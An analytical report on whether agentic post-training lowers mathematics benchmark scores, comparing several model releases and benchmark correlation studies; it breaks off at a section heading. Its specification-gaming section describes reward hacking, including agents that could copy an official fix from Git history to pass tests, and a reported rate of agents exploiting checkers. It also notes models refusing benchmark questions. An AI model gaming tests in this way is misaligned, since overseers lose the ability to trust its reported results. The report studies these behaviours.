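# Specification gaming and benchmark regressions after agentic post-training

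## What are agentic post-training, narrow benchmarks and specification gaming?

Agentic post-training trains a language model, a program that has learned to predict text, to do work on a computer by running commands, editing files, reading the results and trying again. Developers compare successive versions of a model on benchmarks, which are scored sets of standard tasks. Narrow benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions with checkable answers. Others set long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps. A new version sometimes scores higher on the long tasks and lower on the short questions, and one explanation is that the agentic training caused the drop. Judging that explanation requires an understanding of how developers train these models, what the benchmarks measure, and specification gaming, in which a model scores well without doing what the test's designer wanted.

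### How developers train a language model

Language models are trained in stages, and few developers publish every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does this for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token (word fragment) in a text. This stage uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens, concentrating on code, mathematics and general knowledge. A further stage extends the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to about 65,000 tokens.

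Everything after the context extension is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which for the Olmo reasoning models include long written-out trains of thought. Ettinger and colleagues next trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, much of it with checkable rewards. With such rewards, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks them (for example, by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests on code), and the update makes successful attempts more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages up to the context extension took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

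### What changes when the task is agentic

*Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from Kuaishou's Klear team, describes agentic training in which each attempt is a chain of actions, unlike reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the model writes one answer and is scored immediately. At each step of an agentic attempt, the model either writes text or issues a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. The environment runs the call and returns the output or an error message to the model as text. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the format is correct and the task is complete at the end, and 0 otherwise.

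The training algorithm then compares a group of the model's attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets roughly +2.6 and each failure roughly −0.4. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful repair took sixty steps and ten were pointless, training reinforces all sixty. If a repair went wrong only at the last command, training also makes the good steps before it less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

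Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps produced the result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes in its review of the field that this gets harder as the interaction gets longer. The Klear team partly addressed the problem by also rewarding individual tool calls in tasks where they knew the correct sequence in advance. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, formalizes the distinction by treating the model as a decision-maker in a sequence of states, some of which it can observe only in part.

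*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) illustrates the practical difference by applying both kinds of training to the same 32-billion-parameter model on coding problems. Without tools, the model had 32,768 tokens to write one train of reasoning and submit its code. In the agentic version, it had 61,440 tokens, up to 72 turns, and a terminal where it could run any shell command and see the output.

Agentic data can also make up most of the data in supervised fine-tuning. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes training a small model in three steps with increasingly long contexts. Between the 64,000-token step and the 256,000-token step, the agentic share of what the model learned to produce rose from 5.7% to 68.9%, while the share of reasoning data from science and mathematics fell from 82.7% to 22.4%. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks came last.

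The order of stages matters because later training can overwrite earlier skills, which researchers call forgetting. The GLM-5 team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University (*GLM-5*, 2026) ran reinforcement learning on reasoning first, then on agentic tasks, then on general ones. Throughout, they used distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions, to preserve skills from earlier stages and prevent "catastrophic forgetting". They evidently took the risk seriously, but experiments would be needed to measure how much mathematical skill the model would have lost without distillation.

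### A mathematics paper and a computer terminal

The usual narrow benchmark in this debate is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America sets for strong school students. It has two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II, each with 15 questions whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. Evaluators of AI models generally combine the two, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, does for the 2025 edition. The combined test has 30 questions, so each is worth about 3.3 percentage points of the score.

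The first problem of the 2025 AIME I (Art of Problem Solving, *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*) asks for the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A model can solve the problem in one uninterrupted piece of reasoning, and a program grades the answer by comparing a single integer.

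Terminal-Bench instead gives the model a computer to use. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution. One of the launch tasks was to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from its source code. An early agent running GPT-4.1 installed a text editor, could not operate it properly, and gave up without trying another tool. AIME problems do not test this ability to operate software.

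In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the checker runs after the agent has finished and scores the environment the agent leaves behind (*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, 2026). A task passes only if every test succeeds, according to the scoring rules in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. The benchmark has changed a good deal since then. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and the highest score in Artificial Analysis' independent results, *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, is 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro.

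*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to software repositories. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained code bases, and 731 of the tasks are public. The agent receives a code base and a description of a fault or missing feature, and has to produce a patch. The patch gets credit only if it passes the tests that the original code failed and doesn't break the ones that already passed. The reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files, and the work may take a professional hours or days.

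An agentic score therefore reflects programming knowledge, but also how well the model chooses tools, recovers from errors and judges when a job is done. It also depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and sets its limits. The Klear team list Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, with one harness and at 52.8% with a simpler one. AIME involves much less of this software, so its scores are easier to interpret, but they cover very little of what an agent does.

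### Long inputs and long tasks

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes long context from long horizon, two abilities that both involve a lot of text and that discussions of agents often confuse. Context length is a property of the model, the number of tokens it can attend to at once, whereas horizon length is a property of the task, the number of decisions or actions it requires. An agent can work through a very long task within a short context if its harness keeps summarising earlier steps.

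In the standard test of long-context retrieval, a model must answer a question that depends on a "needle", a fact or short passage placed in a "haystack" of unrelated text (*The First Drop of Ink*, 2026). Models can excel at this before any agentic reinforcement learning. The GLM-5 base models scored 100% on one such test at 128,000 tokens before post-training, although their mid-training had included long agentic documents.

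*Haystack Engineering* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they generally handled one long, noisy input better than several noisy rounds of reasoning, in which a model's own earlier output could mislead it. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had this trouble. Both models are now old, and the size of the gap may have changed, but a good retrieval score still doesn't measure how well a model does long-horizon work.

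### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In reinforcement learning, people also call it reward hacking. The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, assuming that points would be a good proxy for finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race, despite catching fire and crashing into other boats.

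Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification. The boat agent did what it was rewarded for, and a weaker learning algorithm might never have found the lagoon. Better training can therefore produce more gaming if the reward stays the same.

Coding agents have an equivalent. Deng and colleagues built each SWE-bench Pro task from two consecutive entries in a project's history. The agent starts from the older entry, and the newer one contains the fix. If the newer entry is still in the log kept by Git, the tool that stores this history, an agent can submit the official fix and pass every test without repairing anything itself. For the evaluation in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the model's developers altered the official test environment to prevent this, but the precaution doesn't show how often agents copy the fix. In 13.8% of attempts at *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software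 tasks, agents tried to get around the intended work by exploiting the environment or the checker. The figure includes unsuccessful tries.

A mathematics test without tools gives a model fewer ways to game the score, because there are no files to search. But the model can still get credit for an answer it remembers. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent competitions, found eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, most of them among the easier ones.

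### What a lower score can mean

In this report, a regression means that a newer version of a model scores lower than an older one on the same test. The term doesn't imply a particular cause, and there are three quite different possibilities.

The model may have lost the ability, which is forgetting in the strict sense. In that case, later training has changed its parameters so that it can no longer solve problems its predecessor solved, regardless of how an evaluator words the question or how many tokens the model may use.

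A model can also fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. It may refuse a task, stop too early, or reach its token limit before it gives an answer, and each of these scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. According to the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, the remaining errors in version 4.0 are largely refusals and outputs that exceeded the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had trouble staying within its limit. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and thought it might help. These failures can still matter in practice, because a user who never changes the settings doesn't get an answer either.

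The measurement may also have changed. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Under their numbering system, users need to rerun models after a change in the first digit and regrade saved runs after a change in the second, but can keep old scores after a change in the third. AIME has no such system, and the exam year alone can make a large difference. Ettinger and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scores 70.3% on AIME 2024 and 56.3% on AIME 2025. A chart comparing an old model's 2024 result with a new model's 2025 result could therefore show a 14-point fall even if the two models were equally good.

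### The claim

The claim to examine is that heavy agentic post-training lowers scores on narrow mathematics benchmarks while it improves performance on long-context and agentic tasks. Each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

The claim about mathematics is causal, so testing it requires scores from before and after the agentic training, on the same problems and under the same settings. Public releases rarely allow this comparison because much else changes between them. For instance, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters to GLM-4.5's 355 billion, a different attention mechanism and more pre-training data. Any of these differences could explain a change in its mathematics score.

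The half about agents requires gains on tasks held out of training and checkers that an agent cannot easily fool. Long-context work needs separate tests. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,000 coding tasks, rewarding only the outcome. On long-context tests outside coding, this standard training "struggles or regresses". The paper proposes a rival method, so its baseline deserves some caution, but the result still shows that agentic training does not automatically improve long-context work.

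Mathematics results also cannot substitute for agentic ones. The blog post *Post-Training for Reasoning Is Not Post-Training for Agents* criticizes the practice of testing most new training methods almost entirely on mathematics and reasoning problems. Its author suspects that the methods do worse over long tasks, where small errors accumulate, but acknowledges not having run enough experiments to confirm this.

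## Have newer models scored lower on mathematics while improving as agents?

Some newer models have scored lower on mathematics while improving as agents, but the drops were small, and the best-known examples do not fit this pattern well. The clearest evidence would be a model that scored lower than its predecessor on mathematics but higher on agentic and long-context tasks, with the same evaluator running the same tests on both models.

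The table compares four pairs of successive versions. The Gemini scores come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), and the GLM scores from Zhipu AI's model card, *GLM-5.1*. The Claude Opus scores are second-hand. Two blog posts, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) and thezvi's review *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, relay them from Anthropic's system card. The Next Web (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra.

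| Older → newer version | Newer version released | Mathematics (%) | Agentic tasks (%) | Long context (%) | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March → May | May 2025 | AIME 2025: 86.7 → 83.0 | SWE-bench Verified: 63.8 → 63.2 | MRCR, 128,000 tokens: 94.5 → 93.0; 1 million: 83.1 → 82.9 | Google |
| GLM-5 → GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | AIME 2026: 95.4 → 95.3; HMMT Nov. 2025: 96.9 → 94.0; HMMT Feb. 2026: 82.8 → 82.6; IMOAnswerBench: 82.5 → 83.8 | SWE-bench Pro: 55.1 → 58.4; Terminal-Bench 2.0: 56.2 → 63.5 | – | Zhipu AI, in *GLM-5.1* |
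| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 | April 2026 | – | SWE-bench Pro: 53.4 → 64.3; BrowseComp: 83.7 → 79.3 | MRCR v2, 256,000 tokens: 91.9 → 59.2; 1 million: 78.3 → 32.2 | Anthropic, relayed by *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4: 83.0 → 97.6 | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 37.3 → 57.9 | – | OpenAI, relayed by The Next Web |

A dash means these sources don't report a score for both versions. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad problems with short answers, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level problems. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the open web. In MRCR, a retrieval test, a long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them.

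### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's model card compares a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025 with an update from 6 May. The comparison is better controlled than most because Google ran both versions through the same interface with default settings, counted a single attempt at each question, and averaged several trials on the smaller tests.

The AIME score fell by 3.7 points, slightly more than one question out of 30, but the coding scores rose. On LiveCodeBench, where a model writes programs to solve set problems, the score rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. On Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, it rose from 74.0% to 76.5% when the model rewrote whole files and from 68.6% to 72.7% when it wrote only the changes.

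LiveCodeBench and Aider mostly test short, self-contained pieces of coding, so gains on them are weak evidence that the model lost mathematical ability in exchange for agentic skill. The score on SWE-bench Verified, the card's only test of agentic coding, fell by 0.6 points. Google's harness generated several attempts at each task and used the model to rescore them, so the result partly reflects how well the model judges its own work. Both long-context scores also fell slightly.

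The card gives scores for both versions on 12 measures, counting the two lengths of MRCR separately. Ten fell, and only the two coding tests rose. Vibe-Eval, an image-understanding test, fell by 3.8 points, about as much as AIME. If agentic training had displaced mathematics in particular, the agentic score should have risen, and image understanding would have had no obvious reason to fall so far. The pattern looks more like the result of tuning for code, with small losses nearly everywhere else.

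Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) confirms from independent tests that the May version scored lower than the March version on some evaluations. It reports that the June version fixed those regressions and improved well beyond them, scoring 80% on LiveCodeBench and 84% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The overview doesn't name the tests that regressed in May or give an AIME result for June, so it doesn't show whether mathematics in particular recovered. Still, Google produced a model with strong coding and better general results within about a month, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between the two.

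### GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

GLM-5.1 comes closest to fitting the pattern of lower mathematics scores alongside better agentic performance. Zhipu AI released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 in April. It describes GLM-5.1 as its flagship model for "agentic engineering" and says the model can keep improving a piece of work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls.

All 11 agentic results in Zhipu's table improved. The score rose from 35.9% to 42.7% on NL2Repo, where the agent builds a whole code repository from a description, and from 48.3% to 68.7% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. In Vending Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, the final balance grew from $4,432 to $5,634. Among the benchmarks scored in percentages, the smallest gain was 1.4 points, on τ³-Bench.

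Three of the four mathematics scores fell, but two of the drops were negligible, at 0.1 points on AIME 2026 and 0.2 on HMMT February. Zhipu must have averaged several runs to get 95.3% on AIME, because a single run through the 30 questions gives 93.3% for 28 correct answers and 96.7% for 29. A difference of 0.1 points between two such averages is meaningless.

The score on the remaining test, HMMT November, fell by 2.9 points, which sampling error alone might explain. GLM-5 had already scored 96.9% on this test, so GLM-5.1 could gain only about three points but could lose many more. GLM-5 scored about 83% on HMMT February and IMOAnswerBench, which left far more room to improve. One of those scores barely changed and the other rose by 1.3 points. Averaged over all four tests, GLM-5.1 scored 88.9% and GLM-5 scored 89.4%. Scores on the science and knowledge tests rose slightly, from 86.0% to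 86.2% on GPQA Diamond and, without tools, from 30.5% to 31.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions.

The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes the model as strong at coding but weaker at reasoning than rival models from Google and OpenAI. That comparison does not show a regression from GLM-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, well above GLM-5.1, but GLM-5 trailed it by almost the same margin.

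The Decoder also notes that no independent evaluations existed when GLM-5.1 came out, so the mathematics and agentic results both rest on Zhipu's own measurements. The size of the agentic gain also depends on the harness. GLM-5.1 beat its predecessor by 7.3 points with Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench, and by 12.8 points with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Most of the other gains are too large to dismiss. For this pair, agentic performance clearly improved and mathematics stayed about level, with one test somewhat lower.

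### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

The largest fall in the table is on a benchmark unrelated to mathematics. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. The agentic coding scores are consistent with this, rising by 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified. thezvi also reports a score of 77.9% on OSWorld, where an agent carries out ordinary computer tasks, compared with 72.7% for Opus 4.6.

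However, the score on MRCR, which tests long-context retrieval, fell by 32.7 points with 256,000 tokens of text and by 46.1 points with a million. Agentic coding improved sharply in the same release, which contradicts the part of the claim that says long-context and agentic performance improve together.

The leading explanation is that Opus 4.7 thinks less on this kind of test. Opus 4.6 let users set a fixed thinking budget, the number of tokens to spend on reasoning before the answer. Opus 4.7 replaced this with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, Anthropic acknowledges in the card that Opus 4.6 does much better at this kind of retrieval with 64,000 tokens of extended thinking. thezvi also believes that Opus 4.6 got its high score from a very large thinking budget that Opus 4.7 does not support.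 If so, Opus 4.7 may have kept more of its retrieval ability than its score of 59.2% suggests, although users still get the worse result.

Other scores make this plausible. The system card attributes the drop on BrowseComp to Opus 4.6 making better use of extra computation, with a limit of ten million tokens. Opus 4.7's score on Humanity's Last Exam also varied with effort, from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at the second-highest setting and 54.7% at the highest. That twelve-point spread is larger than most of the differences between versions in the table, but much smaller than the fall on MRCR. Only running both models on the same MRCR prompts with equal thinking could show how much of that fall remains.

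Anthropic also changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The same text now takes 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. If the evaluators kept the text of each MRCR question the same, a prompt of 256,000 tokens could have grown to about 346,000 for the new model. The extra length probably explains little of the drop in score, because Opus 4.6 lost only 13.6 points when the length roughly quadrupled, from 256,000 tokens to a million.

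A real loss of ability therefore remains possible. thezvi reports that Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks, found declines on two other narrow tests. On a test of generalizing from examples to a theme, Opus 4.7 scored 72.8, down from 80.6 for Opus 4.6, and refusals did not contribute to the drop. On an extended version of the New York Times word puzzle Connections, Opus 4.7 refused more than half the questions. It scored 90.9% on those it answered, compared with 94.7% for its predecessor, but the scores aren't quite comparable because Opus 4.7 chose which questions to answer. thezvi links the weak spots in general to flaws in adaptive thinking, so these results don't settle whether the model lost ability.

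GraphWalks is a second long-context test, in which the model has to trace connections through a network of linked nodes written out as text. With prompts of between 256,000 and a million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% at searching outwards from a node and about 76% at finding the nodes that link to a given one. thezvi gives these scores without Opus 4.6's, so they don't show whether Opus 4.7 did better or worse than its predecessor.

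Opus 4.7 scored 69.3% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, according to thezvi, who again gives no score for Opus 4.6. Both models have scores on AIME 2026, but from different evaluators. Zhipu's table lists Opus 4.6 at 95.6%, and LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME 2026* lists the newer model at 90.0%. The evaluators may have used different prompts and thinking limits, and the difference amounts to fewer than two questions, so these scores don't establish whether Opus 4.7 got better or worse at mathematics.

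The agentic results are less uniform than the coding scores suggest. Scores fell by 4.4 points on BrowseComp, an agentic test, and from 91.3% to 89.1% on DeepSearchQA, which requires several steps of searching for information. On Vending Bench, Opus 4.7 ended with $7,971 at high effort, just under the $8,018 of Opus 4.6, but with $10,937 at a more expensive setting. Reporting only one of those two runs could make the new model look slightly worse or much better.

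One early user quoted by thezvi found coding sessions of 400,000 to 500,000 tokens much improved. A single impression deserves little weight, but this one doesn't contradict the MRCR result, because an agent working on a code repository can reopen a file when it needs a detail, while MRCR requires the model to pick out one passage among near-copies in a text it has already received.

### Versions that improved at both

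GPT-6 Astra improved on both mathematics and agentic tasks, scoring 14.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 20.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Next Web reports that its score on a benchmark of scientific workflows rose from 22.4% to 64.6%.

These figures come from OpenAI. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test, FrontierMath, has disclosed that OpenAI funded the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it, according to Vellum, a software company that reviewed the results. This could make OpenAI's models look better than they should against other developers' models. It matters less when comparing two OpenAI models, since both presumably had the same advantage.

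Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is also strong at both mathematics and agentic work. OpenAI's table, which Vellum reproduces, lists it at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and Anthropic claims that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. This is good evidence that one model can have both abilities, but showing that both improved would require an earlier model's score on the same mathematics test. The next version, Fable 5.1, also scores 87.8%.

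Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, after Fable 5, and scored only 73.2%. This should not be counted as a regression, because Opus 5 belongs to a different line of models and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is not more capable overall than Fable 5. The card reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in agentic coding, computer use and long-horizon office work, as well as in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

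Public results for the November 2026 releases are favourable but don't cover competition mathematics. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and costs about 17% less per task. Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a version of Humanity's Last Exam, which contains some mathematics. None of the nine is a mathematics competition, so a model's index score could rise even if its AIME score fell by several points.

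The versions that improved at both show that agentic post-training doesn't always leave a new version worse at mathematics. The training could still lower a model's mathematics score below what it would otherwise have been. If a better base model raised the score by 20 points and agentic training then lowered it by five, the release table would show only the net gain of 15. This could have happened with GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

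### Why release tables cannot show the cause

None of these four pairs clearly shows a model getting worse at mathematics while improving as an agent. GLM-5.1 fits the pattern, but its losses in mathematics are close to zero. The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on mathematics but did not improve on its agentic test. Opus 4.7 has no matched mathematics score, and Astra improved in both areas. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often the pattern occurs, and even a clear case would not show that agentic training caused it.

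Opus 4.7 is the best-documented example of how much besides agentic training changes between releases. Its knowledge extends to the end of January 2026, according to thezvi, and that of Opus 4.6 to May 2025, so Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on newer data. It also has a new tokenizer, which suggests changes well before the agentic stage, because developers normally choose a tokenizer before pre-training. During training, Anthropic also experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyberattack abilities without reducing others. Any of these changes could affect a benchmark score, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. Even less is known about GLM-5.1, because its model card does not describe how its training differed from GLM-5's.

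Changes in test conditions also make scores harder to compare. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, and Anthropic advises users to adjust their prompts and harnesses accordingly. Keeping the old prompt may lower the new model's score because of a mismatch that a careful user would fix, but rewriting it means the two models are no longer tested under the same conditions.

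A score may combine answers from two models. Claude Fable 5 refuses some prompts, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer them in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis index, at 64.9, with the substitute answers included. Its standing dropped significantly when independent evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A comparison with an earlier version could therefore show a rise or a fall depending on how the evaluator treated refusals.

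Developers also choose which test results to publish, and dropping or replacing a test removes a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on AIME 2025, while the mathematics result that thezvi picks out for Opus 4.7 comes from a harder olympiad. Zhipu reported long-context retrieval for the base models of GLM-5 but not for GLM-5.1. There can be good reasons to drop a test. LayerLens describes AIME 2026 as saturated, with most leading models clustered near the top, so it is little help in telling which is better.

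This selection probably hides more regressions than it creates, because developers have little to gain from advertising lower scores. Even so, Google listed ten declines in one table, and Anthropic published a retrieval score that had dropped by more than half.

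## Are models that are better agents usually worse at mathematics?

Models that score well on agentic benchmarks usually score well on mathematics too, because stronger models do better on nearly everything. Statistical studies have also found a weaker pattern in which some models, mainly older versions of Claude, are better at agentic tasks and worse at mathematics than their overall ability would predict.

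### Scores mostly rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* measures how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories, so a benchmark from another category predicts a model's rank almost as well as one from the same category.

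Agentic tasks had no category of their own, so the 0.68 does not directly compare agentic work with mathematics. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. It reports that SWE-bench Verified scores correlate strongly with AIME scores. Terminal-Bench has a similar but noisier relationship with competition mathematics.

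The wide range of release dates inflates all these correlations. METR Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common. A mathematics penalty of a few points could easily go unnoticed in a sample where the best and worst models were released years apart.

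Comparing models from the same period reduces this problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this using two mathematics tests, a coding test and a general knowledge test, none of which is agentic. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation between tests was still 0.90. It was only 0.43 among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models specifically for reasoning. Models may have become more specialized, but the later group has only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Scores on some of the tests were also close to the maximum by then, which leaves little variation to correlate.

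### What remains after removing overall ability

Principal component analysis can separate overall ability from other differences between models. Given a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. For example, suppose a mathematics test and an agentic test have a correlation of 0.7 and are put on the same scale. The first component is then their sum, which accounts for 85% of the variance, and the second is their difference, which accounts for the other 15%.

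The second component in this example has a negative weight even though the two scores rise together. This happens whenever the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight. The method requires the products of each benchmark's two weights to add up to zero, so some weights in the second component must be negative. A negative weight alone is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though it is informative which benchmarks get one.

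Greg Burnham applied the method to real scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). His data came from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used the highest score when a model had results at several reasoning settings. Many scores were missing, so he estimated each from its five nearest neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.

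The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock AIME, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. So in the largest pattern in the data, mathematics and agentic coding scores rise together.

The second component has these as its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
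|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Ordinary computer tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball will land | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

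Burnham at first thought that the component seemed to capture being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague told him that it was simply Claude, which led to the name "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

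Mathematics is the weakest part of this contrast. Both vision tests have larger negative weights than FrontierMath Tier 4. The seven benchmarks in the table account for over 80% of the total weight, and the mock AIME is not among them. The analysis therefore gives little reason to expect good agents to do badly on competition mathematics in particular.

The component may also be partly noise. Burnham compared its size with those of components from random data of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis, and found it only borderline significant. Filling in missing scores adds some uncertainty too. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are mostly other Claude models, filling in its missing scores from theirs will make the family look more uniform than it is.

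Even if the contrast is real, the negative weight on mathematics means that a Claude-like model does worse at mathematics than its overall ability predicts, not that it does worse than its predecessor. If a new version's mathematics score rises from 20% to 30%, but models of similar overall ability usually get 40%, the version has improved at mathematics and would still look more Claude-like. A low score on this component also doesn't make a model a poor agent. GPT-5 is at the un-Claude-like end, along with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, but Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 on its general index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

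### Claude's weakness in mathematics has narrowed

Epoch AI later measured the same contrast more directly by calculating separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method. The general index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps every benchmark's D and α from the general index and estimates C again from the mathematics scores alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well on other things.

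Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, do better in software engineering than their general index would suggest. Claude models score below their general index in mathematics, but the gap is within one point for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, smaller than for earlier models. One point is a small difference on this scale, where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

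This is some evidence against the idea that being a better agent makes a model worse at mathematics. If it did, the mathematics gap should have persisted along with Claude's advantage in software engineering, but it nearly disappeared. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Epoch AI needs only two mathematics benchmarks to calculate the index, and an estimate based on so few can be noisy. The index is also a poor measure of whether a model's mathematics got worse in absolute terms. Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the gaps show only how a model compares with others.

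### Other analyses do not find the same contrast

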